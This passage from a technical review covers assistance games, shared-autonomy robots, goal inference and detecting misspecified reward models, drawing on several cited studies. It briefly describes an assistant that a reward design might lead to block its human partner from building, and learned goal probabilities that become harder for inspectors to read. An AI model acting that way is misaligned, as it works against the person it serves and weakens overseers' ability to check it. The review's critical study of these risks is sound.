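With a prior of 0.2 on the wide shape, the robot's belief in it rises only to 0.33. The robot still thinks the tall shape is likelier, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. Putting the third block on top would not help either, since the robot would then be certain of the tall shape and add a block at the side. Whenever the prior is below 1/3, the person has no way to get the wide shape.

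Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an inference ceiling. A higher β can't raise the belief above it, because the formula already assumes a person who never makes a mistake. The belief is limited because placing a block at the side is sensible for both shapes. In a longer task, each additional block at the side would double the odds of the wide shape, but here the blocks run out.

Their pragmatic robot gets past the ceiling by reasoning in four steps:

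1. It imagines a person who works alone and has no preference about which of the tall shape's two blocks to place first.
2. It imagines a literal robot that learns from that person and sometimes makes mistakes.
3. It imagines a pedagogic person who knows how this literal robot behaves and picks the block that gets the best result from it.
4. It interprets the real person's block as the choice of that pedagogic person.

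Suppose the prior is 0.2 and the imagined robot makes Boltzmann-type errors with β = 1. Someone who wants the tall shape would get it 66% of the time after placing a block at the side and 88% of the time after placing one on top, because a block on top makes the imagined robot certain of the goal. They would therefore choose the top, while someone who wants the wide shape has to choose the side. Each placement now identifies one shape, so a pragmatic robot that sees a block at the side concludes that the person wants the wide shape and completes it.

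The method depends on the imagined robot making mistakes. If it made none, it would finish the tall shape after either block, and a person who wanted the tall shape would have no reason to choose the top. The method also needs a fairly reliable person. If the pedagogic person has β = 5, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.71. At β = 1, the belief rises only to 0.31, and the robot builds the wrong shape.

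Signalling does not reduce the reward in this game, because the top is as good a place as the side for the first block of the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward. The office-supply game does not meet these conditions, because the person with θ = 0.49 had to give up 0.02 points to signal.

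### When the robot is wrong about how people signal

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, object that a pragmatic robot depends on an assumption about people that may be false, and that a literal robot does better when it is. The block game illustrates this, and the table gives the average score when the person wants the wide shape 20% of the time, as the robot expects, and makes no mistakes.

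| | Pedagogic person | Person who acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Literal robot | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The pragmatic robot does badly with people who aren't signalling. Half of those who want the tall shape happen to start at the side, and the robot takes this to mean they want the wide one. The literal robot scores the same whether or not the person is signalling.

This asymmetry also holds outside the block game. A literal robot is by definition the best partner for someone who acts as if alone, so a pragmatic robot can't do better with that person. People who adapt to a literal robot do so because it raises their shared score, so the robot does at least as well with them as with people who don't adapt. Wrongly assuming that people act as if alone therefore can't lower the score below what the designer planned for, but wrongly assuming that they are signalling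 can. In the block game, the pragmatic robot scores higher than the literal one only if more than half of its partners signal in the way it expects.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control whether or not its model of them is accurate. The pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what the person does, so they can achieve either shape, whereas they can't achieve the wide shape with a literal robot and a low prior.

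The reply replaces the average score with the score a person could achieve if they knew how the robot works. That measure suits someone who uses the robot every day and can learn, or be told, to start on top for the tall shape. It is less relevant to a visitor who meets the robot once. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac compared the two robots by calculation, without human participants, so they have not shown how quickly people pick up such a code. Until someone does, a designer could use a literal robot with strangers and switch to a pragmatic one for partners whose past actions show that they are signalling.

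### Making the planning fast enough

Planning over all the beliefs the robot might come to hold takes a lot of computation, even when the robot only has to remember its current belief, and the coordinator's 59,049 rules add to it. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoided searching through these rules. Because the person knows θ, the planner can work out their best action separately for each possible θ. With three actions and ten goals, it evaluates 30 cases instead of 59,049. The method finds the same optimum and also allows for people who don't act perfectly.

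The saving is exponential, but the robot still has to plan over beliefs, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider too slow while a person waits. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player, but it works only in games with a free signal for every goal.

Laidlaw and colleagues gave up exact solutions so that their assistant, AssistanceZero, could handle the enormous number of possible houses in Minecraft. They fixed a model of the person and trained the assistant to respond to it as well as possible. As Shah and colleagues had shown, fixing the model leaves a POMDP with only one player, so the coordinator's rules are no longer needed. However, the accuracy of that model limits how well the assistant can help a real person.

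The building site is a grid of 1,100 locations, each either empty or holding one of nine types of block. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing it incorrectly loses 1. Some jobs, such as digging a foundation, need little knowledge of the house, while adding decorations needs a lot.

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from the reward alone. The assistant soon learned that most blocks it placed were wrong, and it ended up building almost nothing. They got slightly better results by adding a training signal and rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. But they warn that this reward could be dangerous, because it might lead the assistant to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

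AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to produce four outputs: promising actions for the assistant, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the person's next action, and the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house, which is the assistant's belief about the goal. A tree search, similar to those in chess and Go programs, then uses these outputs to try out sequences of moves. It scores each move by its average reward over the houses that are possible under this belief.

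The next table shows the results of 1,000 building sessions with houses that the assistant had not seen in training. A program that imitates human players stood in for the person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

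A version of AssistanceZero without the network's memory layers contributed nothing (−0.6%). A robot needs some memory to form a belief about its partner's goal, though it can discard the history once it has that belief.

### Which person to train with

An assistant trained with an unrealistic partner may not help a real one much. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human partner, using recordings of five people building houses, sometimes alone and sometimes with a skilled human helper. The table shows four of the models. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicts what people do when building alone.

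| Model of the person | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained to maximise reward | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero, trained to maximise reward | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO model, which approximates a Boltzmann-rational human, built far faster than real people and predicted their actions less accurately than any other model. The two models trained to maximise reward also produced the worst assistants. These results are a strong reason for caution about using the Boltzmann formula in large tasks, although they cover only one way of approximating it in one game. The imitation model fell behind real people because its small errors accumulated. Combining imitation with planning gave a partner that was predictable and about as fast as a person,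 and Laidlaw and colleagues used it to train their final assistant.

Recordings of people with a helper also give designers a practical way to avoid the dispute between literal and pragmatic robots. If people signal to their helpers, the data will include those signals, so the designer doesn't have to assume how they signal.

The final AssistanceZero assistant cut the simulated person's building actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate the skilled human helper cut them only to 241. That comparison favours AssistanceZero, because it had trained with the same simulated person. A study with 16 real people is a better test. After a practice round, each participant built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with an experienced human player. The order varied, and participants were not told which helper was which.

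Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human assistant. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). Several liked how it learned from corrections.

The study shows that an assistant can plan around a hidden goal in a task with far too many possible goals to list, but not how much of the benefit comes from staying uncertain about the goal. To measure that, Laidlaw and colleagues would have needed a second assistant that made the same predictions but built the most likely house as if certain of the goal.

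### Guarantees over many rounds

AssistanceZero has not been proven to do well with a new partner. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* provides guarantees for a simpler setting, in which a person and an assistant start without a common code and play many short rounds. In each round, the person sees their current preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Both then see the reward, so the assistant has more to learn from than the robot in a CIRL game.

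The measure of success is *assistance regret*, which compares the players' total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight:

assistance regret = α × best pair's total − total achieved

With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion pairs, too many to try one by one. The algorithms in the paper avoid this search and guarantee that regret per round shrinks towards zero for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. In the long run, the players therefore earn on average at least 63% of what the best pair would have earned.

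That limit exists because it is hard to choose a good code. Suppose the person has five gestures, and each of the robot's actions suits some preferences but not others. The best code uses the five actions that together suit the most preferences. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% of the best result on every problem of this kind, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and a designer with a small game can often find the best code by trying every possible code.

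Total regret grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so halving the regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on how the person will announce a change of code, regret grows roughly as the square root of T, and halving it per round takes only four times as many. Even a short briefing for the user could therefore prevent a lot of trial and error.

The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm too, which people won't do in everyday use. But the proof is still useful to designers, because it relies on the person rarely changing how they signal and the assistant adapting quickly when they do. An interface that keeps the meaning of each gesture stable would help the person signal consistently.

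The guarantee also requires that preferences do not react to play. They can change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the first round. Suppose there are three drinks and the person has only two gestures. A fixed code can serve only two of the drinks, but the best code in hindsight leaves out the drink the person wanted least often, so it succeeds in at least two-thirds of rounds. If preferences can react to play in the worst possible way, the person will always want next a drink that the players get right at most half the time. The players then fall short of the best fixed code by at least one round in six on average, however long they play. Real preferences are unlikely to react this badly, but the guarantee does not cover even a person who comes to like whatever the robot keeps serving.

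## Sharing control before the goal is certain

A person with a joystick can usually push in only two or three directions at once, while a robot arm may have seven joints. In shared autonomy, the person's commands and the robot's commands control one machine together. AssistanceZero could leave the player alone and build in another corner, but an arm can only move one way at a time, so any help takes some control away from the person. The robot also has to start helping before it knows what the person is reaching for.

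### From a joystick push to a movement

Many times a second, the software repeats four steps:

1. It lists the candidate goals, such as the objects within reach.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal from the latest joystick input.
3. It chooses a command that would help with the likely goal or goals.
4. It combines this command with the person's and sends the result to the arm.

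Suppose the objects on a table are 40 cm ahead of the robot's hand, with a cup 10 cm to the left and a tissue 10 cm to the right. The robot gives the cup a probability of 0.55 and the tissue 0.45. In fact the person wants the tissue, and pushes the joystick straight towards it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, score a push partly by its cosine similarity to the movement that would suit each goal. This is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. A simplified version is:

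P(push | goal) ∝ exp(k × similarity)

The constant k acts as the rationality parameter. From 40 cm away, the directions of the two objects are only 28° apart, so the push has a similarity of 1 to the tissue's direction and 0.88 to the cup's. At k = 2, the push raises the probability of the tissue from 0.45 to only 0.51. If the hand were level with the objects and halfway between them, the two directions would be opposite, and a push toward the tissue would raise the probability from 0.45 to 0.98. The evidence is therefore weakest early in a reach, when the robot could help with the most remaining movement.

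The robot must not count its own movements as evidence of the person's goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) calculate the probability of each goal from the person's input alone. They point out that if the robot inferred the goal from the arm's path, it would move towards the cup, see the arm approaching the cup and become surer that the person wanted it.

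The simplest way to combine the two commands is linear blending:

a = (1 − β) × human command + β × robot command

This β is a blending weight between 0 and 1, not the rationality parameter of the Boltzmann model. The person has full control at β = 0, and the robot does at β = 1.

The robot still needs a command to put into the formula. Its plan for the cup is to move 4 cm forward and 1 cm left each second, and its plan for the tissue is to move 4 cm forward and 1 cm right. If it averages the plans by their probabilities, as Chen and colleagues' robot does, it moves 4 cm forward and 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 cm left each second. After ten seconds, the hand would be 1 cm left of the midpoint between the cup and the tissue, and it would grasp neither.

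Committing to the likelier goal has a different drawback. At β = 0.5, the person's push of 1 cm to the right and the robot's push of 1 cm to the left cancel out, and the hand goes straight ahead. With the averaged plan, it would move 0.45 cm to the right. Blending can fail even when the person and the robot agree on the goal. If the person steers left around a vase and the robot steers right, the average of the two paths runs into the vase.

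### Helping with what the goals have in common

In a cautious approach called predict-then-act, the robot waits until it is confident of the person's goal before assisting. This wait can take up most of the task. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that the robot may not be able to predict the goal confidently until the person has nearly reached it.

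Yet both plans in the example begin with 4 cm forward, so the robot could give that part of the help at once. Hindsight optimisation, the method in the 2015 paper, finds such common ground by choosing the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

expected cost of a = Σ P(goal) × cost of a if that is the goal

The robot calculates the cost of an action, including everything that follows it, as if it will learn the true goal at the next step. This makes the calculation fast enough to control a moving arm, because the robot can plan for each goal separately and then add up the results. It also means the robot assigns no value to gathering information, unlike the robot that asked whether its owner wanted coffee or tea. Javdani and colleagues think this suits shared autonomy, because the person is constantly supplying information anyway and would probably be frustrated by a robot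 that stopped to ask questions.

What the robot does between two goals depends on the designer's cost function, for example when the hand is already level with the cup and the tissue.

| Position of the hand | Expected distance to the goal (cm) | Expected squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 10 | 100 |
| 1 cm left of the midpoint | 9.9 | 99 |
| At the cup | 9 | 180 |

A robot that minimises squared distance stops 1 cm to the left, the same useless spot that averaging led to, while one that minimises distance drifts towards the cup. Javdani and colleagues used a cost function closer to distance, which added a constant amount for every step until the hand was near a target, plus a penalty for departing from the person's command. With this function, the forward pull in the example is almost as strong as if the robot knew the goal. The leftward pull is only a tenth as strong as if the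 robot were certain of the cup, so a modest push to the right can outweigh it.

Ten people with robotics experience used hindsight optimisation and a predict-then-blend system to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. The blending system helped only once the hand was near an object. With hindsight optimisation, people finished faster (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021). But they rated their willingness to use it at 4.1 on a seven-point scale, against 4.9 for blending, and leaned towards blending when they compared the two directly, though neither difference was statistically significant. One participant said hindsight optimisation was quicker but disliked feeling that it had a mind of its own.

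People who liked the robot's help changed how they worked. One person let the robot do most of the reaching and never steered along one axis, because all three objects were oriented the same way. Those who preferred blending often steered against the robot's help.

### Keeping options open instead of guessing

Goal inference here relies on a model of how people push a joystick, and it can fail if the model is wrong. In *AvE* (Du et al., 2020), the robot instead increases the person's *empowerment*, defined there as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states the person could reach. Someone in a hallway with one open door can get to one room. Without knowing which room they want, a robot can open three more doors, so that they can get to four rooms and their empowerment rises from log₂ 1 = 0 to log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

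Exact empowerment takes too long to compute in most tasks, so Du and colleagues use a faster approximation. Their method can't outperform a robot that knows the goal, and they recommend it for situations where the goal is hard to infer. It also can't help a person who wants fewer options, such as someone trying to shut a door to keep the heat in.

Giving one person more options can leave another with fewer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes a case where a bystander's actions led to different outcomes without a trained assistant, but all led to the same outcome once the assistant was helping its user. A robot would have this effect if it cleared its user's path by stacking boxes against a colleague's door. A designer who chooses empowerment to avoid guessing people's goals still has to decide whose options count.

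### Learning how much to help

A fixed blending weight gives the robot too much control when it is unsure of the person's goal and too little when it is sure. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network called BRACE to set the weight from moment to moment. The network takes in the probability of each goal, as well as the distances to nearby obstacles so that it can help more in narrow gaps.

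Twelve people used BRACE to steer a cursor past obstacles to a target. The weight given to the robot's input averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clear. The table compares BRACE with three of the other conditions, including IDA, an earlier system that intervenes only when it estimates that its action is better than the person's.

| How much the robot helps | Success | Time (seconds) |
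|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 72.1% | 8.44 |
| As much as the person chooses | 86.8% | 4.50 |
| All or nothing (IDA) | 92.5% | 5.07 |
| As much as BRACE chooses | 98.3% | 3.30 |

When a simulated person and robot arm worked together to put a cube into one of three similar bins, BRACE succeeded in 86% of trials and IDA in 68%. But BRACE needs an expert policy that can already reach every goal, which is hard to get outside a laboratory.

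Farhadi and colleagues also prove that the best blending weight falls as the goal becomes less certain. The proof assumes that extra help is worth more for the true goal than for the average goal. This is true of moving sideways, where the robot should hold back, but not of moving forward, which is worth the same whether the person wants the cup or the tissue. Hindsight optimisation can therefore help even when the goals are equally likely, without contradicting the proof.

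BRACE adjusts its goal probabilities during training to improve the final result. In a test, success was 94.9% with this adjustment and 81.5% when the researchers froze the probabilities after fitting them to recorded movements. But the adjustment can make the robot harder to inspect. If assigning too high a probability to one goal near a wall leads to better steering, the network will learn to do that, and someone inspecting the robot can no longer read the probabilities as a plain estimate of what the person wants.

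### Goals that nobody listed in advance

The cup and the tissue were on the robot's list of possible goals from the start. In a real kitchen, the person may want to open the oven, wipe a plate or do something the designer never thought of. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a large language model writes the list and updates it as the scene changes. For example, after the person opens the oven, the model may add "put food in the oven".

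The technique is a particle filter, which tracks something hidden by keeping a set of guesses, reweighting them as evidence arrives and replacing them over time. The software asks the language model for goals many times and estimates how much of the range of plausible goals it has covered:

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed only once ÷ all proposals)

If exactly one goal has come up only once in 20 proposals, coverage is 95% and the software stops asking for more. It discards that goal and gives the others starting probabilities in proportion to how often they came up. It then uses cosine similarity to update the probabilities from the person's joystick input. If the input points away from what the robot would do for every goal on the list, the robot stops helping, and the language model takes the mismatch into account in its next proposals.

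This robot intervenes much less than one using hindsight optimisation. Its blending weight is zero until one goal has a probability above 0.8, so it would not help while the cup's probability is 0.55. Above 0.8, the weight is only 0.1, so that the person can always override the robot.

In a study with 12 people, participants succeeded about as often and about as quickly as with the joystick alone, but spent less time steering. The robot had no prepared skills for some of the tasks. It wrote its own code for these after watching the person do them, and by the third attempt everyone succeeded. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred this assistant to the joystick and to two other assistants. Participants complained that one of the other two resisted their inputs and that the other kept interrupting with the wrong goal.

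In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the person gives the robot open-ended goals by voice. The robot uses an unmodified pi-0.5, the vision-language-action model that failed to follow most preferences in Li and colleagues' tests. The model makes the long reaching movements by itself. Such models often fail when grasping or releasing objects, so the robot prompts the person to take over with the joystick just before either step.

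While the person steers, Assistron treats the joystick command u as a noisy measurement of the action a that they intended:

P(a | u) ∝ P(u | a) × P(a)

P(a) is the model's distribution over actions. Suppose the model would go left to the cup (−1) with probability 0.55 or right to the tissue (+1) with probability 0.45, and never in between. The person nudges the joystick to +0.3. Linear blending with equal weights averages this with the model's mean action of −0.1, giving 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.1, which again steers the robot between the objects. If joystick errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula above gives the tissue a probability of 0.90, so the robot will most likely go all the way to the tissue. In a test on one task, this posterior blending produced significantly shorter paths than linear blending.

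Seventeen novices had seven minutes to tidy a table using Assistron. The task had five subtasks, such as putting a grape in a drawer and a pen in a cup.

| Control | Average time (seconds) | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick alone | 305.9 | 96.3% |
| Assistron | 324.5 | 91.3% |
| Model alone, with spoken commands | Ran out of time | 13.7% |

Assistron was slightly slower and slightly less successful than the joystick alone, but with Assistron people used the joystick for only about 135 seconds and spoke for about 48. They reported less mental and physical effort with Assistron and even rated it as quicker, but they trusted it less and felt that it did less of what they wanted. People who were slow with the joystick saved the most time. This result is encouraging for people with motor impairments, for whom Song and colleagues designed the system, although none took part in the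 study.

The help in Assistron and the 2015 study made the work easier, but people did not fully accept it. Fu and colleagues' robot, which almost everyone preferred, took the least control. The tasks and participants differed too much between studies to prove that people preferred it because it took less control, but a designer who wants people to accept the help has some reason to start with a low blending weight.

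### Letting people see the robot's guess

Someone who can't tell what the robot has inferred doesn't know whether to let go of the joystick or steer against the robot. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to communicate the robot's inference. Twenty-five people used a robot arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a more cluttered table. The researchers kept the inference and blending the same and changed only the feedback. A screen showed either a box around the object the robot inferred the person wanted, or boxes and probabilities for all the candidates. Spoken feedback gave the same two levels of detail.

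With any of the four kinds of feedback, the robot's guess matched the person's goal more of the time and changed less often than with no feedback. The software was identical, so the improvement must have come from people steering more clearly once they could see a mistake. Adding the probabilities had no measurable further benefit, and people's preferred display depended on the task.

| Preferred option | Shelving | Sorting |
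|---|---|---|
| Box around the inferred goal | 24% | 48% |
| Boxes and probabilities for all candidates | 52% | 16% |
| Spoken goal | 12% | 16% |
| Spoken probabilities | 0% | 8% |
| Assistance without feedback | 8% | 4% |
| Joystick alone | 4% | 8% |

Trust rose significantly only when people sorted recycling with the single box, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Several changing numbers give people more to keep track of on a crowded table.

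A robot can also reveal its guess by the way it moves, which doesn't require anyone to look at a screen. An efficient path to the tissue starts out much like a path to the cup. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, have the robot exaggerate the difference. It scores each possible movement by its progress towards the inferred goal plus a multiple of its legibility:

legibility = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | most similar other goal)

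The probabilities come from a Boltzmann model of how a person would move towards each goal. A robot that has inferred that the goal is the tissue therefore swings to the right early.

In a simulation with two neighbouring targets, Liu and colleagues paused the movement halfway and questioned 20 participants. With ordinary assistance, people felt that the robot had understood them in 38% of trials, and they correctly named the goal it had inferred in 54%, little better than chance. With moderately legible movement, both figures rose to 96%. A stronger setting raised them to 99%, but some people found it too assertive.

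Fifteen other people then tried legible movement on a real arm, with legibility given a weight of 1 instead of the 5 or 10 used in the simulation. They pushed the joystick 27% less than with ordinary assistance, but each reach took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). For someone who tires easily, the reduced effort is probably worth the extra second.

Chen and colleagues use resistance to convey the robot's guess about the person's goal. Their robot moves sluggishly when the person steers away from the inferred goal and, once it is confident, pulls towards that goal. Twelve people tried it, sometimes with instructions to change goals partway. When people switched back and forth, ordinary blending left the person's and the robot's commands further apart than no assistance did, and adding resistance brought them closer together. Ten of the 12 preferred the added resistance. But it also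 pushes people towards the inferred goal, so someone who changes their mind may at first have to work against the robot.

### Errors that last for one reach

The mutually adaptive robot with the two bottles tried to change people's goals, but the systems here leave the choice of goal to the person. The robot always aims to help with that goal. It usually updates its estimate of the current goal rather than any lasting reward weights.

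A wrong guess about the person's goal is easier to undo than a wrong change to the robot's objective. If the robot heads for the cup when the person wants the tissue, the person sees the hand go the wrong way, pushes back and loses a few seconds. The next reach starts with a new estimate of the goal. If the drink robot misreads a stumble as caution and puts more weight on avoiding risk, it may take the long route for weeks, and its owner may never connect the longer route with the stumble.

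How easily a person can correct a wrong guess still depends on the control weights. When Liu and colleagues' robot is confident and close to its inferred goal, the person's share of control falls to 0.2. If the person then pushes fully to the right and the robot fully to the left, the result is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the hand keeps moving left until the robot's belief about the goal changes. With Fu and colleagues' weights, the same inputs give 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which moves the hand right. Liu and colleagues did not test the case where the robot is confident but wrong, and they warn that its assertive movements could make such an error harder to ignore.

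The belief can also be slow to change. Fu and colleagues never let the probability of a goal exceed 0.95. Suppose the cup's probability is at this limit when the hand is midway between the objects. At k = 2, one push towards the tissue raises the tissue's probability from 0.05 to 0.74. If the robot had been 99.9% sure of the cup, the same push would have raised the tissue's probability only to 0.05.

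Some errors still matter after the reach ends. If the arm knocks over a cup, a new estimate of the person's goal won't undo the spill. Fu and colleagues' robot also keeps the code it writes from people's corrections, so a clumsy correction could affect later tasks.

Starting afresh also discards useful information. In the 2015 study, some participants steered against the assistance even when the robot would have given the same assistance had it known their goal. They apparently wanted to reach the object by a different path, which no estimate of the goal could capture. A robot that forgets everything after each reach will offer them the same unwanted path next time, and they will have to push against it again.

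## Detecting that the learned objective is wrong

A robot that keeps its weights from one task to the next saves its owner from repeating corrections, but it also keeps its mistakes. Suppose the drink robot's owner is usually in a hurry, with w = 0.2. The robot has a loud motor, and the short route passes the owner's desk. One morning the owner pushes it onto the long route to finish a phone call in peace. The robot's reward function covers only risk and time, so it cannot represent this reason. As in the earlier example at β = 0.5, the push raises its mean weight on risk from 0.32 to 0.53.

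### How a push about noise becomes a weight on risk

The robot also uses the false weight in other jobs. That evening it unloads the dishwasher, and it can carry the plates in one tall stack (risk 6, time 2) or a few at a time (risk 0, time 7). The two methods tie at w = 0.45. The push moved the robot's w past that point, so the robot now chooses the slow method instead of the tall stack. By the owner's real weights for risk and time, the tall stack is better, scoring −2.8 to the slow method's −5.6.

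Further trips with the drink make the error worse. The robot now takes the long route, and the owner leaves it alone because the desk is quiet. The robot counts this as more evidence that the owner is cautious, and after two such trips its belief has risen from 55% to 97%. This is called *misspecification*, which means that the robot's model leaves out the true explanation, so no amount of data can correct it.

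The robot could also misinterpret the same push for other reasons. If a box blocked the short corridor and the robot's sensors missed it, the owner had only one route available, but a robot using the Boltzmann model would still interpret the push as a choice between two. If the owner tripped and fell against the robot, the push expressed no preference. The robot may record an identical push in every case, but the right response differs. It needs a new feature to represent noise and a better model of the owner's options to account for the box, and it should learn nothing from the fall.

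### Checking whether any weights explain the push

Keeping a belief over many possible weights does not solve this problem, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed that the robot should also estimate whether any of them fits. They use the rationality parameter β for this. Instead of fixing it, the robot infers it from the person's behaviour along with the weights θ:

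new belief in (θ, β) ∝ P(push | θ, β) × old belief in (θ, β)

If the push makes sense under some set of weights, the probability shifts to those weights and a high β. If it makes sense under none, the probability shifts to low values of β. At low β, the model predicts near-random behaviour, so the push provides little information about θ. In their later paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu and colleagues call this inferred β the robot's *situational confidence*.

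The full calculation is too slow for a robot that has to react while someone is pushing it. Bobu and colleagues therefore estimate β from effort. They assume that people who want to change a feature the robot knows about will do so without wasting force. If a much smaller push would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, the person probably wanted something else. The value of β that makes the push most likely is:

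estimated β = k / (2λ × (|u|² − |u\*|²))

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the robot's features, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the cost of effort. Suppose k = 2 and λ = 1, and only force towards the long route changes the features. Because the owner wants the robot away from the desk, much of the force may go sideways.

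| Force towards the long route | Force sideways, away from the desk | \|u\|² − \|u\*\|² | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 0.06 |

To find out which values of β should count as low, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a particular feature of a robot arm's movement, such as its height above a table. They then calculated what β the robot would have estimated with and without that feature in its model. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot had the feature (p = 0.0017). These recordings let the robot convert an estimated β into a probability that its own features explain a push. It then scales the usual update for physical corrections by p, which combines that probability with how well the corrected path suits the new weights:

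new θ = old θ + α × p × (Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path))

When p is 1, this is the rule Bajcsy and colleagues used. In the earlier mug example, that rule changed the weight on height by −0.3. A robot with p = 0.1 would change it by only −0.03.

Bobu and colleagues tested the method with another 12 people, who corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The robot had a feature for the fault in only half the tasks. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended up with features closer to the correct ones than a robot that learned from every push at full strength (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the two robots did equally well (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they did not feel that the robot understood or completed the task better. This is to be expected, because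 discounting a push about a missing feature keeps the robot from learning something false about the features it has, but doesn't teach it the missing one.

### When a wrong explanation fits well

A missing feature is hard to detect if it correlates with one the robot has. Bobu and colleagues asked people to demonstrate how to carry a cup while keeping it away from their body. The robot had features for efficiency, height above the table and distance from a laptop, but none for distance from a person. From one starting position, no combination of its features explained the demonstrations, and its confidence was low. From another, some people's paths also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were trying to keep the cup away from the laptop.

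The drink robot is vulnerable to the same error, because its long route is both quieter and safer. If the owner pushes it onto that route with no wasted force, the estimated β will be high and the robot will learn the false weight on risk almost in full. It could detect the mistake only where the quieter route is not the safer one, for instance in a building whose safest corridor passes the desk. Adding features in advance reduces the chance of leaving one out, but it also gives the robot more wrong ways to explain any single push. Bobu and colleagues conclude that a robot with a richer model needs more varied data to detect that something is missing.

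Low confidence can also be a false alarm. When people demonstrated how to keep a cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's feature added up the cup's height at every moment, so the best path by that measure dropped to the table at once and stayed there. Single demonstrations therefore looked careless, although all 12 together were enough to identify the right feature. Even when the alarm is correct, the robot can't tell from it whether it lacks a feature or has the wrong model of how people choose. If it is working on a task with the person, it could stop and ask.

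### Values and errors in the same behaviour

The difficulty of telling a wrong reward from a wrong model of the person is not limited to one method. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward function into actions. The planner includes the person's skill, biases and carelessness. A robot observes only the behaviour and has to infer both. If an owner always sends the robot by the long route, for example, the owner may prefer that route or may be choosing it by mistake.

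| What the owner values | How the owner chooses |
|---|---|
| Safety | Picks the best route |
| Danger | Picks the worst route by their own values |
| Nothing | Takes the long route regardless |
| Doing exactly what they do | Picks whatever is rewarded at once |

All four accounts predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Watching the owner in more rooms can reduce the ordinary ambiguity about a rational person's weights, but it can't resolve the ambiguity between reward and planner, because a planner can be wrong in every room. If the robot makes no assumptions about the planner, whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

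Preferring the simplest account does little to identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. Adding only two minus signs to the program turns someone who loves safety and chooses well into someone who loves danger and chooses badly, so the two accounts are almost equally simple. The last two accounts in the table are simpler than a realistic one, because a program that contains the behaviour can generate them with almost no extra code. A realistic account must also specify how strongly each bias acts and when. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the odd accounts for any reasonable programming language, but they argue informally that realistic accounts are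 complex.

People judge one another's aims and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would determine the rest.

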